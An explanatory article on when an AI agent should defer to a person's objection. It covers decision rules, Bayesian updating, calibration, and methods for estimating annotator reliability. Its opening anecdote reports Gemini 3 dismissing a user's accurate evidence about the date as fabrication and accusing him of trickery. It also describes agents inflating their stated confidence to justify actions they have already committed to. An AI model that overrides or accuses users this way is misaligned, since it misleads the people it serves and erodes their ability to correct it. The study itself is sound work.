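# Estimating human expertise and reliability to decide when an AI agent should defer

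## When an agent should defer, and what it must know about the person

An AI agent is a program that takes its own actions to carry out tasks for someone, such as answering questions, writing code or driving a car. If the person objects to what the agent is doing, it can defer or carry on. Which is better depends largely on how likely the person is to be right. The agent has to estimate that likelihood, and researchers in machine learning, robotics and philosophy have proposed several ways to do so.

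In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Gemini 3, then Google's newest model, that the year was 2025. The model insisted it was 2024, the last year its training data covered. Storyboard18's news report *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) says that Karpathy showed it articles, images and screenshots of Google searches, and that the model called them fabrications and accused him of trying to trick it. Karpathy had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool. With search on, the model checked the headlines, accepted the date and apologised.

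*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives two cases that suggest agents should not simply believe people. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but it should not hand control to a child who has switched on manual mode by accident.

Some terms will help. Deference means letting the person's answer, order or objection decide, in place of the agent's own judgment. An override is the opposite: the agent acts on its own judgment against a person's order or objection, as Gemini did with Karpathy. An objection is any sign from the person that the agent has it wrong, whether a contrary answer, a correction or a hand on the steering wheel. Reliability is how likely a person is to be right, or to choose what serves their own goals, in a given kind of case. (The car's owner may also have a right to stop her car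 whether or not she is correct about the road. That is a separate reason to yield, and it does not depend on her reliability.)

### The basic rule

The simplest rule comes from work on classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, such as chest X-rays with and without pneumonia. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, consider a system that can either answer or pass the case to an expert. They prove that the system makes the fewest errors if it defers whenever the expert's answer to a case is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best answer.

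Asking takes up someone's time, so the full rule counts that as a loss too. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) state the rule in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*: defer when the agent's expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus the loss from asking. Suppose a wrong answer is a loss of 1 and asking the person is a loss of 0.05. An agent that is 90% sure has an expected loss of 0.10 if it answers. If it defers to a person who is right 93% of the time, the expected loss is 0.07 from errors plus 0.05 from asking, or 0.12. The agent should therefore answer by itself, even though the person is slightly more accurate.

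Chow's older rule, published in 1970, sets a fixed penalty for declining to answer, so a program that follows it declines whenever its confidence drops below a set level. The deferral rule also considers how likely the person is to be right. An agent that is 55% confident should keep a case if the person would do no better than a coin flip. If the burden of asking is small, even an agent that is 95% confident should hand the case to someone who is right 99% of the time.

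Timing also matters for an agent that acts in several steps. Lin and colleagues point out that deferring is most useful before an irreversible step, because a correct objection to deleting a folder helps little once the folder is gone. They also distinguish deferring from asking for clarification, where the agent gets information from the person but keeps the decision.

How often an agent turns to a person doesn't show whether it follows the rule. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small maze in which a language model and a person each steer a figure to the same target. Only one figure moves per turn, and the model chooses which. Three capable models nearly always kept the first move when their own route was shorter or the routes were equal, and gave it to the person in about 80% of the games in which the person's figure was two steps closer. A weaker model,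 Command R, gave most moves to the person with little regard to who was closer. Whenever the capable models gave away the first move, they also recommended a direction, so they used the person's figure without deferring to the person's judgment. That was probably sensible, since the model had a map of the whole maze and the person saw only the part nearby. All four players had co-written the paper, so the percentages are rough.

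### A disagreement in numbers

Mozannar and Sontag's system decides whether to ask the expert without knowing what the expert will say. In a disagreement, the person has already spoken, so the agent no longer has to decide whether to ask, and it can use the answer. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) discusses the standard way to do this, Bayes' rule. For each option, the agent multiplies its own probability for that option by the chance that this person would have said what they said if the option were true, then compares the products.

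Say there are two options, A and B. The agent is 80% sure of A and the person says B. Assume the person is equally accurate whichever option is true, and that their errors are independent of the agent's.

If the person is right 70% of the time, they say B by mistake in 30% of the cases where A is true, so the product for A is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The product for B is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The objection therefore lowers the agent's confidence in A from 80% to 0.24 / 0.38, or 63%, and the agent should still carry on with A.

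If the person is right 90% of the time, the products are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for A and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for B. B then has a 69% probability, so the agent should defer. The two options tie when the person's accuracy equals the agent's own confidence, here 80%, the same threshold as in the basic rule.

All this assumes that the agent knows how accurate the person is, but its estimate could be wrong. Suppose the agent says A with 80% confidence in 100 cases, and A is true in 80 of them and B in the other 20. A person who is actually right 90% of the time will object in 26 cases, wrongly in 8 and correctly in 18. If the agent thinks this person is right only 70% of the time, it will override all 26 objections, even though 69% of them are correct. A person who is actually right 70% of the time will object in 38 cases, wrongly in 24 and correctly in 14. If the agent thinks this person is right 90%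 of the time, it will defer to all 38 objections, even though 63% of them are wrong.

| Person's real accuracy | Agent's estimate | What the agent does | How often that is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | overrides | 37% (the objection was correct) |
| 90% | 90% | yields | 31% (the objection was wrong) |
| 90% | 70% | overrides | 69% (the objection was correct) |
| 70% | 90% | yields | 63% (the objection was wrong) |

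Even with a perfect estimate of the person's accuracy, the agent is wrong in about a third of these disagreements, and a bad estimate roughly doubles that share. Over all hundred cases, including those where the two agree, the agent makes 20 errors instead of 10 if it underrates the better person, and 30 instead of 20 if it overrates the worse one. These two mistakes are equally bad only because 70 and 90 are equally far from 80, and because the example treats every error as equally serious. For a car on an icy road, some errors would be worse than others. An estimate can also be far off and do no harm. If the agent rates someone at 82% who is really at 99%, it still correctly defers, because both numbers are above its own 80%.

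The assumption of equal accuracy on both options matters more than it may seem. Suppose a nervous supervisor says B in 95% of the cases where B is true, but also in 40% of the cases where A is true. When this supervisor says B, the products are 0.32 for A and 0.19 for B, so A is still ahead at 63%. How often a person raises false alarms matters as much for judging their objection as how often they catch mistakes.

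Independence can also fail, most obviously when people see the agent's answer before giving their own. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on questions where a model had low confidence. People who saw the model's suggestions adopted them 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. They therefore rejected 23% of its correct suggestions and 39% of its incorrect ones. A rejection that is only 1.7 times as common when the agent is wrong is weak evidence of an error, and would lower the agent's confidence in its answer from 80% to about 70%.

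Shared information causes a related problem. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that the formula counts the same evidence twice when the person and the model look at the same facts and the model has already extracted all the information in them. The person's objection then adds nothing, but the formula still shifts the agent towards it. The agent has a much better reason to reconsider when the person has seen something it has not. Karpathy was in that position because he could look at a calendar.

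### What "80% sure" has to mean

The decision to defer depends as much on the agent's confidence in its own answer as on the person's reliability, and the agent may be just as wrong about either. Probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that about 80% of the claims given an 80% probability turn out true. Current models are often badly miscalibrated.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve, and state a probability for each. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, the average probability was 62%, but the model solved only nine (10%). It solved three of the eight problems it rated between 80% and 89%. The probabilities were far too high, but they were usable for choosing which problem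 to try next, because a solved problem had a higher rating than an unsolved one about 71% of the time.

An agent needs probabilities to apply the deferral rule. Suppose a model gives itself an 80% chance of solving a problem, and a mathematician who is right about such things 70% of the time says it won't. If the 80% is accurate, combining the two judgments leaves a 63% chance that the model will solve the problem, so it need not defer. But if the model solves only three in eight of the problems it rates at 80%, the mathematician has about an 80% chance of being right, and the model should defer. Eight problems are too few to establish the model's true success rate, but they show clearly enough that it is overconfident.

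Two models can also state the same confidence but differ widely in accuracy. Sánchez (2026) gave several models a chart-reading quiz in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated 98% confidence on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol got 97% right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 84%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that act in steps and found that their stated confidence exceeded their success rate under all three methods it compared. It suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it when asked how sure it is. The paper proposes recalibrating the stated numbers against actual results before treating them as probabilities.

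### Different ways of being right

So far "right" has meant giving the correct answer to a question that has one. For example, if a homeowner tells the agent that runs her heating that the pipes will freeze tonight, her claim is true or false, and the agent can check her accuracy on such claims against a thermometer. But a lot of what people tell agents doesn't answer a question of this kind.

When she sets the dial, she expresses what she wants. Researchers represent this as a reward function, which gives each outcome or action a numerical value. Hers might give ten points to a room at 20 degrees and six to a room at 23, and subtract a point for every euro spent on gas. She knows what she likes far better than the agent does, but she can still fail to choose it, for instance by leaving the dial at 23 because she was in a hurry. An agent can therefore estimate how consistently her choices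 match what she wants, which researchers often express as a single number called the rationality coefficient.

Her choices may also be perfectly consistent but based on a false belief. Some people turn the dial to 30 because they think the room will warm up faster, but an ordinary thermostat doesn't work that way. If the agent takes 30 as the temperature she wants, it will overheat the house. If it treats the setting as carelessness, it will wrongly learn to discount her other choices. It would help to estimate her internal dynamics model, meaning what she believes will happen when she takes an action.

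An agent that obeys every order doesn't need to estimate the person's expertise or reliability. Milli and colleagues compared this policy with acting on a best estimate of what the person wants, in a simplified setting where the person knows the reward function and the robot learns about it from the person's orders. The robot that acts on its best estimate does at least as well on average, and always obeying is the best policy only if the person always gives the best order. The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of the person. Since real models will contain errors, the paper recommends that robots lean towards obedience for now.

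### Why an average is not enough

The r in the basic rule is the person's chance of being right on this case, which can differ from their average because people are better at some things than at others. Suppose a doctor is right 95% of the time about patients she has treated for years and 65% of the time about patients she met today, with equal numbers of each. Her average is 80%. A calibrated agent that is 82% sure in every case would never defer if it used her average, and it would be right 82% of the time. If it deferred on the long-standing patients and decided the new ones itself, they would together be right 88.5% of the time. The 80% estimate is calibrated over her patients as a whole, but an agent that relies on it chooses the wrong decider in half of the cases.

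Systems that learn to defer try to predict the person's accuracy case by case, but they can only distinguish cases using the information they have. If the agent has no record of how long the doctor has known each patient, it can't tell the two groups apart, and 82% is the best it can do by choosing who decides. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this loss remains however well the system learns, as long as the hidden fact changes who is the better judge. They also note that, for deferral in general, the more expert the person is, the more precisely the system must know where that expertise lies, and that a system that knew this completely might hardly need the person.

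Philosophers have reached a similar view of disagreement between people. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) argues that when an advisor disagrees with you, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been, before thinking the question through, if you had been told the circumstances of the disagreement. If you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather and it is hot, your estimate should reflect her record in hot weather. The circumstances may also include how strange her answer looks. If two people split a modest restaurant bill and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280, the first can reasonably suspect that the second made a mistake.

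Elga argues that we shouldn't lower our estimate of someone's judgment merely because they disagreed with us. He imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. If one of them took each disagreement as 70% likely to be the other's mistake, she would end up almost certain that she was the better judge, with no evidence except the disagreements. An agent that lowers its estimate of a person every time they object makes the same error. To find out which of them judges better, it needs to know who turned out to be right.

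## Estimating accuracy from a record of past answers

Suppose an agent's records show that a person answered ten questions whose correct answers later became known, and she got nine right. The obvious estimate of her accuracy is 90%, but ten questions are too few for a precise estimate. Someone who is right only 80% of the time would still get at least nine out of ten right 38% of the time.

The usual correction, the Beta-binomial model, starts from a prior, which is an assumption about how likely each possible accuracy is before any answers come in. Under a uniform prior, every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely. This gives the same estimate as adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to the record, so her 9 out of 10 becomes 10 out of 12, or 83%. The model also gives a 95% probability that her accuracy lies between about 59% and 98%.

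If the agent is 80% sure of its own answer and asking her has no drawbacks, it should defer to her on the next question, because only her estimated accuracy of 83% matters for a single decision. Always deferring to her is riskier, because there is a 32% chance that her real accuracy is below 80%, in which case the agent would do better to keep deciding for itself. After 90 right answers out of 100, the estimate is 89%, the range narrows to 83–94%, and the chance that she is less accurate than the agent falls below 1%.

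With a short record, the prior can decide the matter by itself. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, describe software for estimating the accuracy of raters. Its default prior is worth about eight imaginary ratings, 60% of them right. With that prior, nine out of ten gives an estimate of 77% instead of 83%, and the agent would carry on instead of deferring. Ninety out of a hundred gives 88%, so by then both priors lead to the same decision. (A plain count also gives an answer from three years ago as much weight as yesterday's, which is misleading if the person's skill has changed.)

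### Which mistakes a person makes

A single accuracy leaves out what kind of mistakes someone makes. The nervous supervisor described earlier rarely missed a B but often raised a false alarm. A confusion matrix records such habits. It has a row for each true answer and shows how often the person gives each possible answer when that one is true. Here is an invented matrix for a ranger who sorts photos from wildlife cameras:

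| What the photo shows | She says dog | She says wolf | She says bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Wolf | 40% | 58% | 2% |
| Bear | 2% | 2% | 96% |

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, use Bayes' rule to combine such a matrix with the probabilities of a classifier. If the person says i, the probability that the true answer is j is

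P(j) = C(j, i) × m(j) / Σₖ C(k, i) × m(k)

Here m(j) is the classifier's own probability for j, C(j, i) is the matrix entry for how often the person says i when j is true, and the sum runs over all possible answers k.

Suppose the classifier gives wolf 70%, dog 25% and bear 5%, and the ranger says dog. The products are 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.28 for wolf, 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225 for dog and 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 for bear. Wolf is still ahead at 55%, so the agent should keep its answer. If the classifier instead gives dog 70% and wolf 25%, and the ranger says wolf, then wolf rises to 72% because she hardly ever calls a dog a wolf, and the agent should defer. If the agent knew only her overall accuracy, which is 81% when the three animals are equally common, it would defer in the first case too, with dog at 74%.

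Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of pictures that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had sorted. In both tests, combining the workers' answers with those of a less accurate classifier reduced errors. On small photos in ten categories, the workers were wrong 4.6% of the time, one of the classifiers 6.1% and the combination 2.9%. On noisy photos in sixteen categories, the workers were wrong 10.0% of the time, a classifier 11.1% and the combination 6.6%.

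After ten pictures with known answers, the combination was already more accurate than either the person or the classifier alone, but ten pictures reveal little about an individual's errors. A matrix for ten categories has 100 entries, so most of them have no data and depend on the prior. Kerrigan and colleagues chose a prior that treats the person as about as accurate as the classifier was on its training data. They also drew one worker's answer at random for each picture, so the matrix describes an average worker. To learn how often one ranger misidentifies wolves, an agent needs to see her judge a fair number of them.

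The classifier's probabilities have to be calibrated first. In another test, Kerrigan and colleagues kept a classifier's choices the same and changed only its confidence. The more overconfident they made it, the closer the combined error rate came to the classifier's own, because the human answers had less effect on the result.

As in the earlier examples with two options, the formula assumes that the person and the classifier err independently. A blurred photo breaks this assumption because it makes both more likely to err. Kerrigan and colleagues found that the dependence was fairly weak in their images, but Nalisnick and colleagues have since proved that combining the two in this way loses part of the person's calibration.

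### When nobody knows the right answers

Often there are no correct answers to check a person against. In a dataset from the 1970s, several anaesthetists read the forms of 45 patients and rated each patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. Nobody could look up the correct rating. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates anyway. Their algorithm alternates between guessing the truth and scoring the people:

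1. Guess the true answer for every item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and fill in a confusion matrix for each person. A guess with a probability of 70% counts as 0.7 of a case. Work out how common each true answer is as well.
3. Guess the truth again with the help of the matrices. For each possible answer, multiply how common it is by the chance that each person would have said what they said, then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
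4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Each round's estimates fit the recorded answers at least as well as those from the round before. The algorithm may still stop at a solution that fits better than similar ones but isn't the best overall.

Say Ana, Ben and Cleo each judge whether the same 100 code changes are safe. All three agree on 60 of them. Ana disagrees with both of the others on 5, Ben on 10 and Cleo on 25. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that safe and unsafe changes are equally common and that each person has a single accuracy instead of a matrix.

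If the majority is always right, Ana's accuracy is 95%, Ben's 90% and Cleo's 75%. But with those accuracies, Ana has a 41% chance of being right when she disagrees with both of the others, because her answer gets more weight than either of theirs. The next round therefore gives her partial credit for the five changes where this happens and lowers the estimates for Ben and Cleo, which raises her chance again. The estimates settle at 98% for Ana, 86% for Ben and 71% for Cleo. Ana then has a 79% chance of being right when she disagrees with both, so the algorithm chooses her answer over the majority's, even though it was never told which answers were correct.

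If people err independently, the person who agrees most with the others is the most accurate. Ana agrees with Ben on 85 changes and with Cleo on 70, while Ben and Cleo agree on only 65, so Ana would be the most accurate of the three.

However, agreement alone cannot show that anyone is right. The same 100 judgments fit just as well if Ana is right 2% of the time, Ben 14% and Cleo 29%, and every true answer is reversed. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) states that swapping the true labels along with the error rates leaves the fit unchanged, so the analyst has to assume that at least one particular annotator (a person who labels data) is informative.

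Short records are a problem here too. Pullin and colleagues note that the algorithm often returns probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, as it did in Dawid and Skene's own results. If an anaesthetist has never rated a very sick patient as healthy, the algorithm may estimate a zero probability that she ever will. If she then rated a patient as healthy, that single rating would rule out "very sick", whatever her colleagues said. Adding imaginary ratings to the record prevents this.

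### Separating skill from difficulty

Dawid and Skene's model treats all items with the same true answer as equally hard. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009). Their model, GLAD, gives each person a skill α and each item an easiness β, and sets the chance of a correct answer at 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)). Someone with a skill of 2 is right 95% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1.5, but only 60% of the time when the easiness is 0.2. For someone with a skill of 1, the figures are 82% and 55%. A person with zero skill is guessing. If someone tends to give the wrong answer, whether from malice or a misunderstanding, their skill is negative and GLAD counts their vote for the opposite side.

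In one simulation, half of 1,000 images were easy enough for everyone to label correctly. On the hard half, good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. Majority vote got 11.2% of the images wrong, Dawid and Skene's method 8.4% and GLAD 4.5%. Dawid and Skene's method did worse than GLAD because the easy images raised the bad labellers' average accuracy to 77%. A vote's weight is the logarithm of the odds that the labeller is right, so at 77% a bad labeller's vote gets about a third of the weight of a good labeller's. On the hard images, it should get about an eighteenth.

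The result with real people is weaker. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether the smile in each of 160 photos showed real enjoyment, and two certified experts supplied the reference answers. GLAD matched the experts on 78% of the photos and majority vote on 72%, a difference of ten photos. Answering "no" every time would have matched them on 64%.

GLAD accounts for difficulty, but its single skill number for each person can't separate the nervous supervisor's false alarms from missed Bs. These errors depend on the true answer, and *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) contrasts models of such errors with models of difficulty.

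### Measured gains, and the people who train language models

Simulations give the clearest numbers because the researcher knows the true answers. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators of very uneven quality whose error rates depended on the true category. With three labels per product, majority vote recovered 79.4% of the true categories, and Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.1%. Weighting each vote by the annotator's overall accuracy also recovered 79.4%, so the whole gain came from estimating which mistakes each annotator made. When errors did not depend on the category and no annotators were adversarial, the method's advantage over majority vote shrank to about three percentage points.

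Some uses, such as ranking AI systems, hardly need the extra accuracy that Dawid and Skene's method offers over majority vote. *STABLEVAL* (2026) simulated people scoring AI systems, with up to 40% of the annotators adversarial. Majority vote's scores became much less accurate than those from Dawid and Skene's method, but both methods still ranked the systems correctly more than 98.8% of the time. This result is little reassurance for an agent facing an objection, because the agent needs the right answer in one case.

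Annotators also help train language models by comparing two answers to the same request and saying which is better. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, ran Dawid and Skene's algorithm on 10,461 such comparisons by 227 people, with three possible labels: first answer better, second answer better, or tie. Each person's reliability score is the average of the "correct" entries in their matrix. The mean score was 0.646, and most people scored between 0.5 and 0.8. A few scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. An agent that trusted those low scores would override people it had very little data on.

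Huang and colleagues then trained models on the results, dropping the comparisons that the algorithm judged to be ties (29% of the total, against 12% under simple voting) and giving more weight to those on which reliable annotators agreed. With a common training method, Llama-3-8B's win rate against an older GPT-4 model on a set of difficult requests rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. It fell to 42.5% when they kept the weighting but chose the better answer without the reliability estimates. Some versions of another model, Qwen2.5-7B, gained more on the same requests, but the version trained with the method that had helped Llama dropped from 78.2% to 77.1%.

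These results support the training procedure more than the individual scores. Nobody had correct answers to check the scores against. A second dataset did not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone who gave the first label as one person, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. Training on it still improved most results. They also argue that the scores do not unfairly penalize people who label many ambiguous comparisons. That seems too optimistic, since the model has no term for difficulty and GLAD's simulation shows what can happen without one.

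Dawid and Skene's model assumes one true answer per item, but two people can disagree about which answer is more helpful without either being mistaken. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) argues that this assumption suits errors but not genuine disagreement. Someone with unusual but consistent tastes would get a low reliability score.

### When people share a mistake

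Everything since the anaesthetists example assumes that people make mistakes independently. Suppose that, of the three code reviewers, Ana is always right, but Ben and Cleo learned from the same outdated manual, which leads them both to the same wrong verdict on 20 of the 100 changes. Each also misjudges 5 changes that the other gets right, so Ben and Cleo are each 75% accurate.

The algorithm's only evidence is that Ana disagrees with both of the others on 20 changes, while Ben and Cleo agree with each other on 90. It estimates Ana's accuracy at 78% and the others' at 95% each. When Ana disagrees with both of them, it estimates about a 1% chance that she is right, but she is right every time. More data of the same kind would not help, because with three people the independent model reproduces these counts exactly, so nothing in them shows that the estimates are wrong.

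The best measurements of shared mistakes come from language models that grade other models' answers, usually called judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, created ten judges by giving each of five open models two styles of instruction. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206. By a standard formula, the ten are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or 3.5, independent judges, and even a unanimous verdict from all ten carries no more evidence than that.

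Better judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the same formula, the three are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Coming from different companies did not make them more independent. Human experts may differ from language models in this respect, but they share textbooks and teachers, so assuming that their errors are independent would be rash.

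Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that a rule assuming judges are independent can keep failing on a fixed share of cases however many judges are added, even when each judge's accuracy is known exactly. In their construction, every judge is better than chance, but on some cases nearly all of them give the wrong answer together, and the rule treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence.

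Their alternative gives each pair of judges a number for how strongly they tend to vote alike, which can depend on the true answer. With six language models as judges and no correct answers to learn from, accuracy rose from 82% to 90% at telling whether a text answers a question, from 72% to 79% at recognising toxic comments, and from 61% to 68% at spotting false summaries. Six judges produce many more patterns of agreement than three, so the data can show that some of them tend to vote together.

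An agent with a single user has few patterns to compare. Kerrigan and colleagues offer a version of their method for this situation that uses the classifier's calibrated probabilities to help compensate for the missing answers. But if the agent is confidently wrong about a whole class of cases, it will score the user as unreliable for correcting it and give her later corrections less weight.

Known answers can solve this problem, and a few may be enough. GLAD can hold the true answer fixed for any item that someone has checked, and Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to estimate both accuracy and shared mistakes. The most useful items to check are those where one person disagrees with everyone else and the estimates give that person a very low chance of being right. In the code reviewer example, checking two of the 20 disputed changes would be enough. If the estimates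 were correct, the chance of Ana being right about both would be only about 1 in 8,500.

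## Predicting whether a person will be right on a particular case

A confusion matrix gives the ranger the same chance of mistaking a wolf for a dog in every photo, whether the animal stands in full daylight or is half hidden at dusk. GLAD allows some photos to be harder than others, but it can only estimate a photo's difficulty after people have labelled it. An agent with a new photo needs to predict from the photo itself whether the ranger will be right.

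The usual method is learning to defer. Each training case includes an input (say, a chest X-ray), the true label and one person's answer. Training produces a classifier and a deferral rule, which decides whether the classifier or the person answers each case. The person should have no part in deciding the labels, because they would then look more accurate than they are. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) gives an X-ray example in which the label could come from the consensus of three or more radiologists, and the answer from a radiologist outside that group.

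Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced the approach in *Predict Responsibly*. Older systems, like Chow's, handed over the cases the classifier was least sure about, however well the person would do on them. Madras and colleagues instead trained two neural networks together, one to classify and one to choose who decides (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022, *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*). Training minimises a loss made up of the classifier's errors on the cases the system keeps, the person's errors on the cases it hands over, and a fixed penalty for each handover. In Madras and colleagues' tests, this was more accurate than the older approach at every rate of deferral, and the best systems beat both the person alone and an ordinary classifier alone.

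### The loss, term by term

The second network in that design learns who is likely to do better, which is less than an estimate of how often the person is right. Mozannar and Sontag proposed a loss from which such an estimate can be recovered. They treat "defer" as one more possible answer, so a network that looks for pneumonia chooses between "pneumonia", "healthy" and "defer". It gives each option k a score g(k), and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

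p(k) = e^g(k) / Σⱼ e^g(j)

For a training case with the true label y and the person's answer m, the loss is

L = −log p(y) − [m = y] × log p(defer)

The quantity −log p is close to 0 when p is close to 1 and grows as p shrinks, so the first term trains the network to give the true label a large share. In the second term, [m = y] is 1 if the person was right and 0 if she was wrong, so this term raises the share of "defer" only in cases she got right. In the other cases, any share given to "defer" leaves less for the true label. After training, the system defers if the share of "defer" is at least as large as that of every label.

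Suppose the network cannot tell 100 X-rays apart. Sixty of them show pneumonia and 40 do not, and the radiologist is right about 80 of them, perhaps because she has also talked to the patients. The total loss is

−60 log p(pneumonia) − 40 log p(healthy) − 80 log p(defer)

This is smallest when the shares are in the ratio 60:40:80, or 33%, 22% and 44%. "Defer" has the largest share, so the system hands over all 100 X-rays and gets 80 right instead of 60.

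More generally, let q be the probability that the person is right about a case. The best share for each label is its probability divided by 1 + q, and the best share for "defer" is q / (1 + q). These shares all have the same denominator, so comparing them gives the same result as comparing the probabilities. A perfectly trained system therefore follows the basic rule.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit any pattern. Mozannar and Lang's team built a simple artificial task that can be solved without error using one straight line for the classifier and another for the deferral rule. Existing methods, including this loss, failed to find a good pair of lines.

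### Reading off the person's accuracy

If the share for "defer" is q / (1 + q), then a little algebra gives the person's accuracy:

q = p(defer) / (1 − p(defer))

For the radiologist, this is 0.444 / 0.556, or 80%, the correct value. The formula only makes sense for shares up to 50%, which corresponds to a person who is always right, but softmax can produce any share between 0% and 100%. If imperfect training gives "defer" a 60% share, the formula puts the person's probability of being right at 150%. It also magnifies smaller errors. Near a share of 50%, one extra percentage point on "defer" adds about four points to the estimated accuracy.

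Verma and Nalisnick (2022) showed in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that this happens in practice. They trained a system on small photos in ten categories, with a simulated person who was right 75% of the time on five categories and 20% of the time on the rest. For 39.4% of the test photos, the system estimated this person's accuracy at above 100%, although it was really never higher than 75%.

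Their fix, called one-vs-all, replaces the single choice between all the options with separate yes-or-no questions. One question is whether the photo shows a dog, another is whether it shows a cat, and the last is whether the person will be right. The function 1 / (1 + e^−g) converts each score g separately into a number between 0 and 1. If a is the result for the last question, the part of the loss that concerns the person is −log a when she was right and −log(1 − a) when she was wrong. For the 100 X-rays, this adds up to −80 log a − 20 log(1 − a), which is smallest at a = 0.8. The loss now includes a separate term for her mistakes, and the network estimates her accuracy directly.

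Verma and Nalisnick compared the two versions by their calibration error, the average gap between the estimated probability and how often the person was right. They counted softmax estimates above 100% as 100%.

| Simulated person | Softmax | One-vs-all |
|---|---|---|
| Right 75% of the time on five categories, 20% on the other five | 7.58% | 3.01% |
| Always right on seven categories, guesses on three | 3.32% | 1.68% |
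| Guesses on all ten | 3.72% | 0.68% |

Verma and Nalisnick also tested the softmax and one-vs-all versions on 10,015 images of skin lesions. The "person" was a second neural network that was right 74% of the time and had patient information the classifier lacked. The measured distance between the predicted and true distributions of this network's errors fell from 26.7 with softmax to 8.0 with one-vs-all. The better estimates did not make the systems less accurate overall. With one-vs-all, however, the label probabilities no longer have to add up to 1, so the classifier's confidence is usable only for its top answer. They also warn that one-vs-all may do worse when data are scarce or some categories are rare.

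In *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) prove that the problem affects any loss of this family that treats "defer" as interchangeable with the labels, so softmax itself is not the cause. The probabilities of the labels must add up to 1, but the person's accuracy can be anything from 0 to 1 regardless of those probabilities. Their version therefore keeps softmax for the labels and uses a separate formula for the person's accuracy. They also explain that rounding estimates above 100% down to 100% is a poor fix, because someone who is right 75% of the time would still be badly overrated.

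When there are several people to choose from, an error in the estimate for one can spread to the others. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023) show in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* that the softmax estimate for each person is that person's "defer" share divided by the total share left for the labels. Say a second radiologist is right about 50 of the 100 X-rays. The correct shares are then 35% for deferring to the first radiologist and 22% for the second. If training mistakenly gives the second radiologist 30% and leaves the first one's share unchanged, the estimate for the first rises from 80% to 99%. One-vs-all avoids this by estimating each person separately.

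### Good decisions from bad estimates

A system can choose well between the classifier and the person even when its estimates of the person's accuracy are far off. Cao and colleagues compared a softmax system with a one-vs-all system on noisy photos in sixteen categories, with answers based on data from real people. The softmax system's estimates of the person's accuracy were off by 23 percentage points on average, and the one-vs-all system's by 12, yet their error rates were similar, at 15.1% and 14.2%. On a set of tweets that people had checked for hate speech, the softmax system made fewer errors (8.7% against 9.6%), although its estimates of the person were less accurate.

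The system in the X-ray example would hand over the same 100 images even if it estimated the radiologist's chance of being right at 150%, so testing the whole system's accuracy will not reveal such a mistake.

Tuning that improves the decisions can make the estimate worse. Mozannar and Sontag offer a version of their loss that gives less weight to fitting the labels in cases the person got right, so that the classifier concentrates on the person's mistakes. They report better results when they tune this weight, but their proof only covers the original loss. With half the weight on those cases, the labels in the X-ray example count for 60 instead of 100, and the best share for "defer" becomes 80 / 140, or 57%. The formula then gives the radiologist an accuracy of 133%, even with perfect training.

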